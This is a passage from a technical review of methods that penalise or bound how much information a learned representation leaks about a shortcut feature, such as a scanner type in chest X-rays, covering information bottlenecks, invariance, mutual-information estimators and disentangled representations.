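The bound also fails there. Shadow and scanner together provide 0.83 bits about the disease, compared with 0.53 for the shadow alone, so a sufficient representation has to include the scanner. The four combinations of shadow and scanner correspond to different probabilities of disease (99.4%, 67.9%, 32.1% and 0.6%), so it cannot merge any of them. The most compressed sufficient representation is therefore X itself, with I(X;Z) = 1.58 bits. Achille and Soatto's formula would limit its leakage to about 0.75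 bits, but this representation reveals the scanner completely, which is 1 bit.

An extra term repairs the inequality. Knowing S can reduce the information that Z holds about Y by at most I(S;Y), so for a sufficient representation

I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) + I(S;Y)

In the example, the right side is 1.47 bits, so the bound is vacuous. Further compression cannot help much, because a sufficient representation always has I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Y), and the bound can never fall below I(S;Y), which is 0.71 bits here.

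### What survives as compression increases

A developer could give up sufficiency and compress further. Four simple encoders at the first hospital show what would happen.

| What the encoder outputs | Information about the input, I(X;Z) | Information about the disease, I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow and scanner | 1.58 bits | 0.83 bits |
| Scanner only | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |
| Shadow only | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
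| The same value for everyone | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Suppose Z can take only two values, so it can hold at most one bit. Recording either the scanner or the shadow takes the full bit, but the scanner gives more information about the disease. No other two-valued encoder of this input gives more information than one that records the scanner.

Among these four encoders, the bottleneck objective is highest for the first when β is below about 0.20, for the scanner alone when β is between 0.20 and 0.71, and for the constant output above that. No value of β selects the shadow alone. As the penalty on information rises, the encoder loses the true sign before it loses the shortcut.

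Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) make the general point in *BoRAD*, a paper on detecting defects in manufactured goods, that an information bottleneck can preserve a shortcut if predicting the training labels from the shortcut requires the least information from the input.

Better optimisation would not remove the shortcut. Networks trained with the variational bottleneck tend to collapse under strong compression. Tavakoli and Bose address this by training a network without compression, freezing it, and then fitting a small compressor for each value of β. Across four image datasets, their method averaged 65.6% accuracy, against 57.3% for variational bottlenecks trained end to end. They show theoretically that freezing loses nothing if the frozen representation is sufficient. At the first hospital, however, a sufficient representation contains information about the scanner, and the compressor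 still optimises the same objective.

### When the true feature tells everything

Compression can remove some features that are correlated with the label. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) separates nuisances from redundant factors, which predict the label but add nothing once another feature is known. In photographs of cows and camels, a green background suggests a cow but adds nothing once the animal's shape is known, so an encoder can drop the background without losing information about the label.

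Kudo shows that label smoothing, a common technique that trains a classifier to be slightly less than fully certain, can act as a bottleneck and makes models less sensitive to both kinds of factor. The theory assumes that identical inputs always have the same label. The invented hospital's simplified X-rays violate this assumption because the shadow is wrong for 10% of patients, which also means that the scanner is not redundant.

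### Adding environments

If the true feature is imperfect, the developer needs information beyond X and Y. This can come from dividing the training data into environments, such as hospitals, where the shortcut's reliability differs. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. In the running example, a patient on the portable scanner has a 95% chance of disease at the first hospital and a 50% chance at the second, so no single prediction from the scanner is right at both. A patient with the shadow has a 90% chance of disease at either hospital.

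*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) shows that environments and compression solve different problems. In one example, the true feature determines the label and the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the true one. A classifier that gives the true feature enough weight makes no training errors in any environment, even if it also gives the spurious feature some weight. All such classifiers satisfy the invariance constraint, but a representation with both features has higher entropy, so the bottleneck excludes it.

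In another example, the label depends, with some noise, on whether two true features differ, and the spurious feature is a less noisy copy of the label. The two true features take two bits to encode, while the spurious feature takes only one and predicts the label better in training. The bottleneck therefore excludes the true features, and only the invariance condition can keep them in the representation.

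Their method chooses, among the invariant predictors with low enough training error, the one whose output has the lowest entropy. The theorem assumes that the input is an invertible linear mixture of true and spurious features, and it covers two cases:

- **The true features hold all the information about the label.** The label follows a linear rule on the true features, with a fixed rate of random errors. The true features are bounded, leave a gap on either side of the rule's boundary, and take no values in new environments that were absent from training. The spurious features are a linear function of the true ones plus bounded noise. The bottleneck then reaches the lowest possible error in every environment, with or without the invariance condition, while ordinary training and invariance alone fail.
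- **The true features hold only part of the information.** This case concerns numerical labels, which equal a linear function of the true features plus noise. The noise is correlated with the spurious features in at least one training environment, and the number of sufficiently varied environments is more than twice the number of input dimensions. Invariance then succeeds with or without the bottleneck, and the bottleneck alone fails.

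Only the combination succeeds in both cases, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows which case applies. The conditions are hard to meet for medical images, since even an input of 512 numbers would require more than 1,024 environments in the second case. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that without the condition on new values of the true features, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success in the classification problem.

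The theorem guarantees low error in new environments, which is weaker than a limit on leakage. Ahuja and colleagues show that a classifier can rely on a spurious feature and still generalise, as long as the new environments contain only values of that feature that appeared in training.

Their experiments also show a gap between theory and practice. On a synthetic task of the first kind with three environments, the error was 0.42 for ordinary training, 0.45 for invariance alone, and 0.00 for the bottleneck with or without invariance. With six environments, the error was 0.02 for the bottleneck alone but rose to 0.43 for the bottleneck with invariance. The training procedure replaces the entropy of the output with its variance, and exact invariance with a gradient penalty, so it may not find the solutions the theorem describes.

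### Compressing only what the label does not explain

A variant of the bottleneck penalises I(X;Z|Y), the information about the input that remains in Z once the label is known. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) describes Fischer's version, the conditional entropy bottleneck. I(X;Z|Y) is closer to what a developer wants, because I(Z;S|Y) ≤ I(X;Z|Y) for every shortcut S that affects Z only through the input. A value of zero would therefore prove that Z is independent of all such shortcuts given the label.

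In the running example, though, the penalty is 0.47 bits for an encoder that outputs the shadow and 0.29 bits for one that outputs the scanner. The penalty is again smaller for the scanner because the scanner is more strongly associated with the disease.

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, combine invariant risk minimisation with a penalty on H(Z|Y), which equals I(X;Z|Y) for a noise-free encoder with discrete outputs. They assume that Z is a weighted sum of a true and a spurious feature. They also assume that, given the label, the two features are independent and have the same variance, and the true feature has the lower entropy. Under these assumptions, any contribution from the spurious feature raises H(Z|Y), so a strict enough limit on H(Z|Y) leaves only the true feature.

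The last assumption excludes the invented hospital, where the shadow has the higher conditional entropy. A developer also cannot calculate the correct limit without knowing the true feature, because the limit is that feature's conditional entropy.

### Why environments cannot come from the data alone

Many datasets do not record environments, and several methods try to infer them from inputs and labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They construct two processes that produce the same pooled data:

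- In the first process, feature A causes the label, which matches it 75% of the time. Feature B is a spurious copy of the label that is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- In the second process, feature B causes the label, which matches it 85% of the time. Feature A is the spurious copy, right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

If we pool equal amounts of data from the two environments, A matches the label 75% of the time and B 85% of the time in both processes, and each combination of A, B and label is as probable in one process as in the other. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must treat the two processes alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. This applies to any information bottleneck, since I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) depend only on the encoder and the pooled distribution of X and Y.

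Lin and colleagues tested this on two datasets of coloured digits. In the first, shape was the true feature and colour was spurious; in the second, the roles were reversed. A method that infers environments from a first model's behaviour reached 67.2% test accuracy on the first dataset but only 17.8% on the second. Invariant risk minimisation with the real environments reached 66.4% and 84.7%.

The missing information can come from additional variables, such as the time or place of collection, instead of a full list of environments. Lin and colleagues use such variables to learn to divide the data so that spurious correlations vary as much as possible between the parts. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions on these variables for finding the true features in their setting. For chest X-rays, the date of the image might work if the hospital changed its rules for using the portable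 scanner.

Labels for intermediate concepts are another source of information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) assigns each part of the representation to one labelled concept and penalises any information in that part that the concept does not explain. If radiologists marked the shadow in every training picture and the penalty reached zero, the part assigned to the shadow could contain at most 0.42 bits of information about the scanner, the amount that the shadow itself carries. A hospital that has recorded the scanner for each picture can penalise I(Z;S) directly.

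## Penalising dependence during training

Methods that penalise I(Z;S) must replace it with a quantity they can compute, and only an upper bound on I(Z;S) can support a guarantee.

The encoder that outputs only the shadow on the lung is a convenient test case for upper bounds on leakage. Its true leakage at the first invented hospital is 0.42 bits, so a valid upper bound must be at least 0.42 bits.

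### Correlation as a substitute

Linear correlation is the easiest substitute to compute. Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, recognise sentiment from language, sound and video. They split the representation of each into an invariant part and a spurious part, and their theory requires zero mutual information between the two. They cannot compute mutual information, so they train the parts to be orthogonal. They describe orthogonality as zero linear correlation and a necessary condition for independence.

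Zero correlation is necessary for independence, because the average product of two independent variables equals the product of their averages, but it is not sufficient. Suppose an encoder's output Z is 0 for every patient on the fixed scanner, and +1 or −1 with equal chance for patients on the portable one. The average output is 0 on both scanners, so Z has zero correlation with the scanner S. Yet the absolute value of Z identifies the scanner exactly, so the leakage is a full bit.

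The penalty in their formula is weaker still, because its matrix has one entry for each pair of samples in a batch rather than for each pair of features. For example, suppose a is 1 for the portable scanner and −1 for the fixed one, and the two parts of the representation are (a, −a, 0, 0) and (0, 0, a, −a). The first part for any patient is then orthogonal to the second part for any patient, even though each part reveals the scanner and some features in one part are perfectly correlated with features in the other.

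The penalty seems to help prediction. On CMU-MOSI, a sentiment benchmark, two-class accuracy fell from 89.6% to 86.9% when Mai and Han removed it. This result does not show whether the penalty reduces dependence.

### Adversaries and neural estimators

Adversarial training can detect non-linear dependence. It usually alternates between a few training steps for the encoder and a few for the adversary, a classifier trained to recover the scanner from Z.

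Moyer and colleagues derive this procedure from the identity I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z). For any classifier that assigns a probability r(s|z) to each scanner type, the average of log(1/r(S|Z)), called the cross-entropy, is at least H(S|Z). It equals H(S|Z) only for a classifier that gives the true probabilities. Therefore

H(S) − cross-entropy of the adversary ≤ I(Z;S)

The left side is a lower bound, and the encoder can reduce it either by removing information about the scanner from Z or by storing that information in a form that this adversary fails to use.

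The second outcome does occur. Moyer and colleagues trained encoders to remove gender from representations of US census records, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the finished representations. Always guessing the larger group would be right 67.5% of the time. With an adversarial method that Xie and colleagues had published in 2017, the adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted gender badly, but a new classifier was right 88.8% of the time. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the lower figure in the original paper and say they may have accidentally built a stronger adversary, but a guarantee has to hold against stronger adversaries too.

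*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of S given Z and the adversary's is at most ℓ, then the adversary's score plus ℓ is an upper bound on the leakage. For the shadow-only encoder, an adversary that always answers "50% portable" scores 0 bits, and its ℓ is 0.42 bits. The sum equals the true leakage, but finding ℓ required already knowing the leakage.

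The mutual information neural estimator, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in *MINE* (2018), has the same direction. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, describes it as a classifier that learns to tell real pairs from pairs drawn independently. For leakage, the real pairs are each patient's Z with that patient's scanner, and shuffling the scanner labels within a batch produces the others. A network T gives each pair a score, and

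I(Z;S) ≥ average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

Training T raises the right side towards the true value. For the shadow-only encoder, the best scores are log(0.43/0.25) when shadow and scanner agree and log(0.07/0.25) when they do not, and these give the true value of 0.42 bits. Scores half as large give 0.33 bits, and a network that scores every pair the same gives 0. An encoder that drives the estimate to zero may therefore still carry information about the scanner that T fails to detect.

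In *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020) use this estimator to penalise dependence on a recorded bias. They argue that a fully trained adversary leaves the encoder with gradients close to zero, so developers must keep the adversary imperfect. Their estimator does not compete with the encoder, so they can train it to convergence at every step.

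This helps in practice, because a well-trained estimator is probably closer to the true value. It does not change the direction of the bound, and their objective still minimises over encoders the same quantity it maximises over T. Ragonesi and colleagues also recommend choosing, among models that fit the data well, the one with the lowest estimated information, and they report that such models generalise better to unbiased data. Using this rule to support a guarantee would be risky, because it also favours encoders whose leakage the estimator has missed.

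### Upper bounds from compression and reconstruction

Moyer and colleagues obtain a bound in the useful direction by bringing in the input. The information that Z holds about X and S together splits in two ways:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;S|X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S)

The encoder computes Z from X and independent noise, so once X is known, S adds nothing and I(Z;S|X) is zero. Rearranging gives

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S)

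Leakage is thus the information Z holds about the X-ray, minus what it would still tell someone who already knew the scanner. The subtracted term equals H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S). To handle H(X|Z,S), Moyer and colleagues train a decoder p(x|z,s) that reconstructs the X-ray from the representation and the scanner type. As with the adversary, its cross-entropy is never below the true conditional entropy, but here that error pushes the result upwards:

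I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + average of log(1/p(X|Z,S))

Every bit in Z raises the first term. A bit that helps the decoder rebuild the X-ray lowers the last term by the same amount, so the total stays the same. A bit about the scanner type raises the total, because the decoder already has that information and the last term doesn't fall.

In the simplified example, where the X-ray contains only shadow and scanner, H(X|S) is 0.58 bits. For the shadow-only encoder with a perfect decoder, the bound is 1 − 0.58 + 0 = 0.42 bits. For the scanner-only encoder, it is 1 − 0.58 + 0.58 = 1 bit. Both bounds equal the true leakage, and a worse decoder would only raise them.

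For real X-rays, nobody knows H(X|S). Training can ignore it and still reduce the leakage, because it does not depend on the encoder, but an auditor who wants a number for the leakage cannot ignore it. Without this constant, the total is at least H(X|S), which for digital images is surely far more than 1 bit, so the total could never rule out complete leakage of the scanner type.

The term I(Z;X) also needs an approximation, because it depends on the overall distribution of Z. Moyer and colleagues replace it with the average divergence between the encoder's output distributions over all pairs of inputs in a batch. Each divergence has a simple formula when the outputs are Gaussian, and the average is at least I(Z;X), apart from sampling error.

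On the census data, a new classifier recovered gender from their representation 77.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the adversarial method. This is a clear improvement, but it is still ten percentage points above guessing. Their accuracy on the income task was also slightly higher (84.2% against 83.1%).

Song and colleagues avoid the unknown constant with a looser bound. They drop the subtracted term and replace I(Z;X) by the average divergence between the encoder's output distribution and a fixed distribution r(z):

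I(Z;S) ≤ average of KL(p(z|x,s) ‖ r(z))

The notation includes S because their encoder may receive it as well as X. Otherwise the penalty is the same as in the variational information bottleneck. It is a loose upper bound on the leakage, which it exceeds by I(Z;X|S) plus the divergence between the overall distribution of Z and r(z). For the shadow-only encoder, the penalty is at least 1 bit, which is also the most that any encoder could leak about which of two scanner types was used.

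Song and colleagues point out that the same quantity also limits I(Z;X|S), the information they want to keep. They recommend penalising it for users who value a true guarantee over an informative representation, and using the adversarial term for users who accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit of perfect adversarial training. Users can set a numerical limit on each term, and the method adjusts the weights during training. Song and colleagues also express four earlier methods in the same framework, three of which give the guaranteed term zero weight.

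Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, restore the subtracted term without a decoder. They had found the conditional decoder limiting because it requires a model of how the inputs are distributed. In their method, a scoring function receives one X-ray and the representations of M patients from the same scanner, and must identify which representation belongs to the X-ray. Information about the scanner does not help, because all the candidates share it. The function's score is a lower bound on I(Z;X|S), the information Z contains about the X-ray beyond the scanner type. Subtracting this lower bound from the divergence term gives an upper bound on leakage, with no unknown constant.

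The bound remains loose for informative encoders. If the correct representation is one of the M candidates, the score cannot exceed log M, which is 7 bits for 128 candidates. An encoder with a divergence term of 10 bits would therefore have a bound of at least 3 bits, even though the scanner type contains only 1 bit.

Gupta and colleagues also depart from the bound in training by giving the subtracted term a weight of 2, which worked better in their experiments. Even with perfect estimates, the penalty for the shadow-only encoder would then be 1 − 2 × 0.584, or about −0.17 bits, while the true leakage is 0.42. They prove that a limit on I(Z;S) also limits the demographic parity distance of every downstream classifier, but to use that result, a developer would have to go back after training and recompute the bound with a weight of 1.

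They also use a different task term, I(Y;Z|S) instead of I(Y;Z), because I(Y;Z) rewards storing the scanner type in Z when the scanner predicts the disease. They acknowledge that the conditional term also rewards synergy, which is information about the disease that Z and the scanner type provide only in combination. In the invented hospital, suppose Z records whether a patient's scanner is the unusual one for their disease status. This Z is 1 for 5% of patients whatever their scanner or disease, so it is independent of each, but Z and the scanner type together determine the disease. The conditional term rewards this Z, although a classifier that has only Z could not use it to predict the disease.

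### An upper bound that needs an accurate model

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, start from the complaint that most estimators give lower bounds, which do not suit minimisation. Their contrastive log-ratio upper bound compares real and shuffled pairs, as the neural estimator does, but uses the probability of S given Z as the score:

average of log p(S|Z) over real pairs − average of log p(S|Z) over shuffled pairs

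This quantity is never less than I(Z;S). The difference is log p(s) minus the average of log p(s|z) over all z, averaged over s. It cannot be negative because p(s) is the average of p(s|z) over z, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For the shadow-only encoder, the formula gives 0.94 bits, which is a valid upper bound but more than twice the true leakage.

In practice p(S|Z) is unknown, so a neural network q(S|Z) approximates it. Cheng and colleagues state that with this approximation, the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. In the example, the true probability that the scanner matches the shadow is 86%. A network that estimates this probability as 60% gives a result of 0.21 bits, half the true leakage, and a network that ignores Z gives 0.

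They prove that the bound still holds if the joint distribution implied by q is at least as close to the true joint distribution as to one in which Z and S are independent. When this condition fails, the estimate is off by less than ε, where ε is a limit on the average divergence between the true probabilities and those of q. They argue that a large, well-trained network makes ε small.

That may well be true, but the ε for this network is its cross-entropy minus H(S|Z), which an auditor doesn't know. Anyone who could bound ε could use that bound as Song's ℓ and get an upper bound from an ordinary adversary. The encoder also keeps changing during training, so a network that was accurate a few steps ago may no longer be.

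### Noise that has to stay on

Every bound that uses I(Z;X) assumes that the encoder adds noise. Developers often train with noise and then switch it off, using only the average output for each input. In *InfoCensor*, Zheng and Li (2022) report that the method of Moyer and colleagues does this, and warn that removing the noise probably increases the mutual information.

If the noise has a fixed size, switching it off can never reduce leakage. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because the noisy Z is computed from the average output. Leakage can also rise sharply. Suppose the average output is 0.1 for the portable scanner and −0.1 for the fixed one, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best possible predictor of the scanner then has a balanced accuracy of 54%, and the leakage is below 0.01 bits. Without the noise, the sign of the output identifies the scanner every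 time. A bound computed during training, with the noise on, therefore does not cover the encoder with the noise off.

Zheng and Li therefore keep the noise on after training. They estimate I(Z;S) without an extra network by treating the distribution of Z for each value of S as a mixture of the Gaussians that the encoder produces for the samples in a batch. The mixture is an approximation, so the estimate can be above or below the true leakage, and it becomes less accurate when S has many values. In a Twitter dataset with 22 user identities, a batch of 128 has fewer than six samples per user on average, and there they also add a small penalty on I(X;Z).

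### Exact information for a single neuron

Binary neurons make an exact calculation possible. *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2023) uses networks in which each neuron in one chosen layer computes a probability θ from its inputs, then outputs 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. The entropy of a binary output has a simple formula, so I(Tᵢ;S) = H(Tᵢ) − H(Tᵢ|S) for neuron i can be calculated from how often it outputs 1 on each scanner. If the rate is 60% on the portable scanner and 40% on the fixed one, the neuron carries 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits of information about the scanner. The calculation needs no adversary, decoder or auxiliary model, but it is exact only for the data used to measure those rates.

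A certificate has to cover the whole layer. Cerrato and colleagues penalise the sum of the single-neuron values and offer a proof that this sum is at least I(T;S), where T is the vector of all the neurons' outputs. The proof uses total correlation, TC, which is the sum of the neurons' separate entropies minus their joint entropy and is zero when they are independent:

Sum of I(Tᵢ;S) − I(T;S) = TC(T) − TC(T|S)

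They then assert that the right side cannot be negative, but it can be. Suppose one neuron outputs B, the image detail that is 0 or 1 with equal chance and unrelated to the scanner, and another outputs S XOR B. Each output is independent of the scanner, so the sum is zero. Together the two outputs reveal the scanner completely, and I(T;S) is 1 bit, which makes the right side 0 − 1 = −1.

The inequality holds if the neurons are independent among patients on the same scanner, because TC(T|S) is then zero. The random sampling makes them independent only for a given X-ray, which is not enough. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) needs a similar inequality in one of its proofs and lists the absence of synergy as an assumption. The sum over neurons needs the same kind of assumption to support a guarantee.

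Cerrato and colleagues also test a version that does not depend on this proof. It estimates the distribution of the whole output vector for each value of S by counting how often each pattern of zeros and ones occurs. This captures synergy, but 20 neurons can produce more than a million patterns. Cerrato and colleagues suggest drawing the random outputs repeatedly, which reduces the noise from the neurons but adds no new patients.

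They compared both versions with an adversarial classifier and a variational autoencoder on three datasets, where the attribute to ignore was ethnicity, gender or age. The counting version had the best balance of accuracy and fairness on two, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and the census data, with the summed version close behind. On COMPAS, the penalty weight correlated with measured fairness at 0.92 for the summed version and −0.17 for the autoencoder, while the adversarial classifier responded unpredictably to changes in the weight. A developer can therefore adjust the binary network's fairness more reliably.

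Results were less consistent when random forests were trained to recover the attribute from the representations. The summed version did well on two datasets but hid ethnicity comparatively poorly on COMPAS. Synergy between neurons is one possible reason, though the experiment does not test for it.

Another experiment used handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit in 99% or 99.5% of the training images and was random in the test images. The figures for the other methods come from earlier work by Bahng and colleagues.

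| Method | Accuracy with 99% matching | Accuracy with 99.5% matching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| RUBi, the best earlier method | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Binary layer, counting | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| Binary layer, sum over neurons | 96.0% | 90.6% |

The summed version was the most accurate at both levels, so it was a useful penalty even though its proof is flawed. But test accuracy depends on how the classifier uses the colour, and the layer may still encode it.

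### The bounds compared

The table compares the methods as they apply to averages over the whole population. Only the bounds of Song and Gupta give an upper limit on a whole representation without depending on an unknown constant or an unverifiable assumption about the data, and both are loose.

| Method | Quantity computed | Direction | What must be true for an upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality, Mai and Han | Overlap between two vectors | None | Nothing suffices, since dependent variables can have zero overlap |
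| Adversarial training | H(S) minus the adversary's cross-entropy | Lower | The adversary is the best possible predictor, or its shortfall ℓ is known and added |
| Neural estimator, *MINE* | Difference in scores between real and shuffled pairs | Lower | The scoring network is optimal |
| Moyer and colleagues | I(Z;X) plus the cost of reconstructing X from Z and S | Upper, after subtracting H(X\|S) | H(X\|S) is known and the noise stays on |
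| Song and colleagues | Divergence from a fixed distribution | Upper | The noise stays on |
| Gupta and colleagues | Divergence from a fixed distribution minus a contrastive score | Upper | The score has a weight of 1 and the noise stays on |
| CLUB, Cheng and colleagues | Difference in log-probability between real and shuffled pairs | Upper or neither | The auxiliary model is accurate enough |
| Zheng and Li | Divergence between Gaussian mixtures | Neither | The batch represents the distribution of Z for each value of S |
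| Binary neurons, Cerrato and colleagues | Sum of single-neuron information | Exact for one neuron, upper or neither for a layer | TC(T\|S) is no larger than TC(T) |

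## Splitting the representation into a task part and a shortcut part

A penalty on I(Z;S) is meant to remove information about the scanner from the whole representation. Another family of methods has the encoder output two vectors, one for the disease and one for the scanner, and gives only the first to the diagnostic classifier. The idea comes from research on disentangled representations, in which each part of the representation corresponds to one of the factors that produced the input.

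### What disentanglement promises

In a disentangled representation of chest X-rays, a change of scanner would alter one part of Z, and a change in the shadow on the lung would alter another. Researchers hoped that such representations would be easier to interpret and would reduce the number of labelled examples needed for new tasks. They also hoped to learn these representations from images alone. A developer could then find and delete the part that encodes the scanner, even if nobody had recorded which scanner took each picture.

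Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no unsupervised method can separate the underlying factors for arbitrary data. For any two or more independent, continuous factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every mixed variable depends on every original factor but the joint distribution stays the same.

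For example, suppose the darkness of the shadow, A, and the contrast of the scanner, B, are independent standard normal variables. Then (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. One process might produce X-rays from A and B. Another might start from the two mixtures, undo the mixing and produce the same X-rays. An algorithm that receives only the images cannot distinguish the two processes, and a representation that separates the factors of one process mixes those of the other.

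The theorem doesn't rule out success on particular kinds of data. Real images may have structure that a suitable method can exploit, but the developer has to assume that structure because it can't be confirmed from the images alone.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. All six methods were variational autoencoders, networks that compress each image into a few noisy numbers and reconstruct the image from them. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting weights. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

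Another of their results gives a further reason not to switch off the noise after training. In most of the methods, a stronger penalty made the noisy outputs less dependent on one another but the average outputs more dependent.

Labels remove the ambiguity for the factors they cover. If a hospital has recorded both disease and scanner, a developer can train one part of the representation to predict the disease and another to predict the scanner. But labels alone do not keep information about the scanner out of the disease part, because that information helps predict the disease in the training data.

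### Why the two parts should not be fully independent

One way to keep the task part, Z₁, separate from the shortcut part, Z₂, is to penalise the information they share, I(Z₁;Z₂). This causes problems when disease and scanner are correlated.

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove that if two factors share information but the two parts of the representation do not, at least one part must lack some information about its own factor. If Z₁ determined the disease and Z₂ determined the scanner, then by the data-processing inequality the parts would share at least as much information as disease and scanner do, which is 0.71 bits at the invented hospital. If Z₂ identifies the scanner exactly, a Z₁ that is independent of Z₂ is also independent of the scanner, and no classifier can diagnose the disease from Z₁ with more than 55%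 accuracy.

Methods that learn without labels have a related problem. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) shows that when the true factors are correlated but the model assumes they are independent, a disentangled representation cannot achieve the best fit to the data, so training favours representations that mix the factors.

Funke and colleagues work through a linear example that they can solve exactly. Two factors have a correlation of 0.8 in training, and the model receives a noisy measurement of each. It estimates each factor as a weighted sum of the two measurements.

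| Training objective | Weight on the factor's own measurement | Weight on the other measurement | Variance explained at correlation 0.8 | Variance explained at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction with independent parts | 1.07 | −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction with conditionally independent parts | 1 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The ordinary model uses the other measurement to compensate for noise, which helps only while the correlation lasts. Requiring independent parts makes the model subtract the other measurement, which lowers performance even on the training distribution. The model in the last row scores one percentage point lower in training, but its score does not drop when the correlation disappears.

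The conditional requirement in that row is

I(Z₁;Z₂|Y) = 0 and I(Z₁;Z₂|S) = 0

At the invented hospital, a task part Z₁ that outputs the shadow and a shortcut part Z₂ that outputs the scanner satisfy both equations, although they share 0.42 bits of information over all patients. The requirement removes only dependence beyond what the correlation between disease and scanner explains. If Z₂ identifies the scanner exactly, independence given Y also makes Z₁ conditionally invariant.

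To train a neural network in this way, Funke and colleagues take the cases in a batch that share a label, such as all patients with the disease, and swap the Z₂ values among them. A discriminator learns to tell real pairs of Z₁ and Z₂ from swapped ones, and the encoder learns to make the discriminator fail. They tested the method on celebrity photographs selected so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. An ordinary model failed to recognise 49% of non-smiling men, while the conditional method failed to recognise 25%.

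The exchange works only for categorical labels, and the work it requires grows with the number of attributes and values. The developer also has to know beforehand which correlations to distrust. Since the discriminator is an adversary, its failure does not put an upper limit on the remaining dependence.

### The split-latent design

Medical imaging researchers have mostly used a simpler version, the split-latent design, with an unconditional penalty. One encoder computes Z₁ and Z₂ from the image. A linear classifier, or head, predicts the disease from Z₁, and another predicts the scanner from Z₂. Training minimises

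½ × (disease loss + scanner loss) + λ × D(Z₁,Z₂)

where the losses are cross-entropies, D is a measure of dependence, and λ sets its weight. After training, the hospital uses only Z₁. A developer who released both parts would be releasing the scanner as well.

Fay and colleagues used this approach in 2023 on MRI data from different scanners, with the mutual information neural estimator. D. Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024) object in *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* that this estimator gives a lower bound on mutual information, which makes it unsuitable for minimisation. They use distance correlation instead.

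Müller and colleagues use 75,989 photographs of healthy retinas from 24,336 patients, taken with 14 types of camera. They describe a possible shortcut. If one hospital treats mostly Latin American patients, another treats mostly Caucasian patients, and their cameras produce different hues, a model could infer ethnicity from the hue without learning anything about the eye. They connect the split representation to an image generator, so they can swap one part between patients and see how the picture changes. This could reveal an obvious failure, such as a change of hue when only the ethnicity part has been swapped, but it would not reveal information that has no visible effect.

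### Distance correlation

Distance correlation checks whether patients who are far apart in one part also tend to be far apart in the other. For a batch of N patients, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of patients in Z₁, which gives an N × N table, and do the same for Z₂.
2. Centre each table by subtracting the mean of each row and column and adding back the overall mean.
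3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and take the square root of the average product.
4. Divide by a term that scales the result to run from 0 to 1.

When computed on whole distributions rather than samples, distance correlation is zero only if the two parts are independent. The earlier encoder, which outputs 0 for the fixed scanner and +1 or −1 for the portable one, has zero linear correlation with the scanner but a distance correlation of 0.67.

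A small positive distance correlation is much harder to interpret than zero. Suppose an encoder outputs a random whole number from 0 to 9,999 and adds 0.5 if the scanner is portable. The fractional part shows whether the scanner is portable, so the leakage is a full bit. Yet adding 0.5 barely changes the distances between patients, so the distance correlation is only about 0.0001. A limit on distance correlation therefore does not by itself limit what a classifier can learn about the scanner.

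The measure also has a conditional form. *DISCO* (ICML 2026) derives a conditional independence criterion from a causal model and penalises violations with conditional distance correlation. On six datasets, its methods outperformed or were competitive with existing ones.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy compares two distributions using a kernel, a function that gives a high value to two points close together and a low value to two points far apart. The squared discrepancy is the average kernel value within one sample, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

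A developer could measure leakage by comparing the distribution of Z₁ on the portable scanner with its distribution on the fixed one, or by comparing real pairs of Z₁ and Z₂ with shuffled pairs. The formula that Müller and Berens print in their benchmark instead compares the distribution of Z₁ with the distribution of Z₂.

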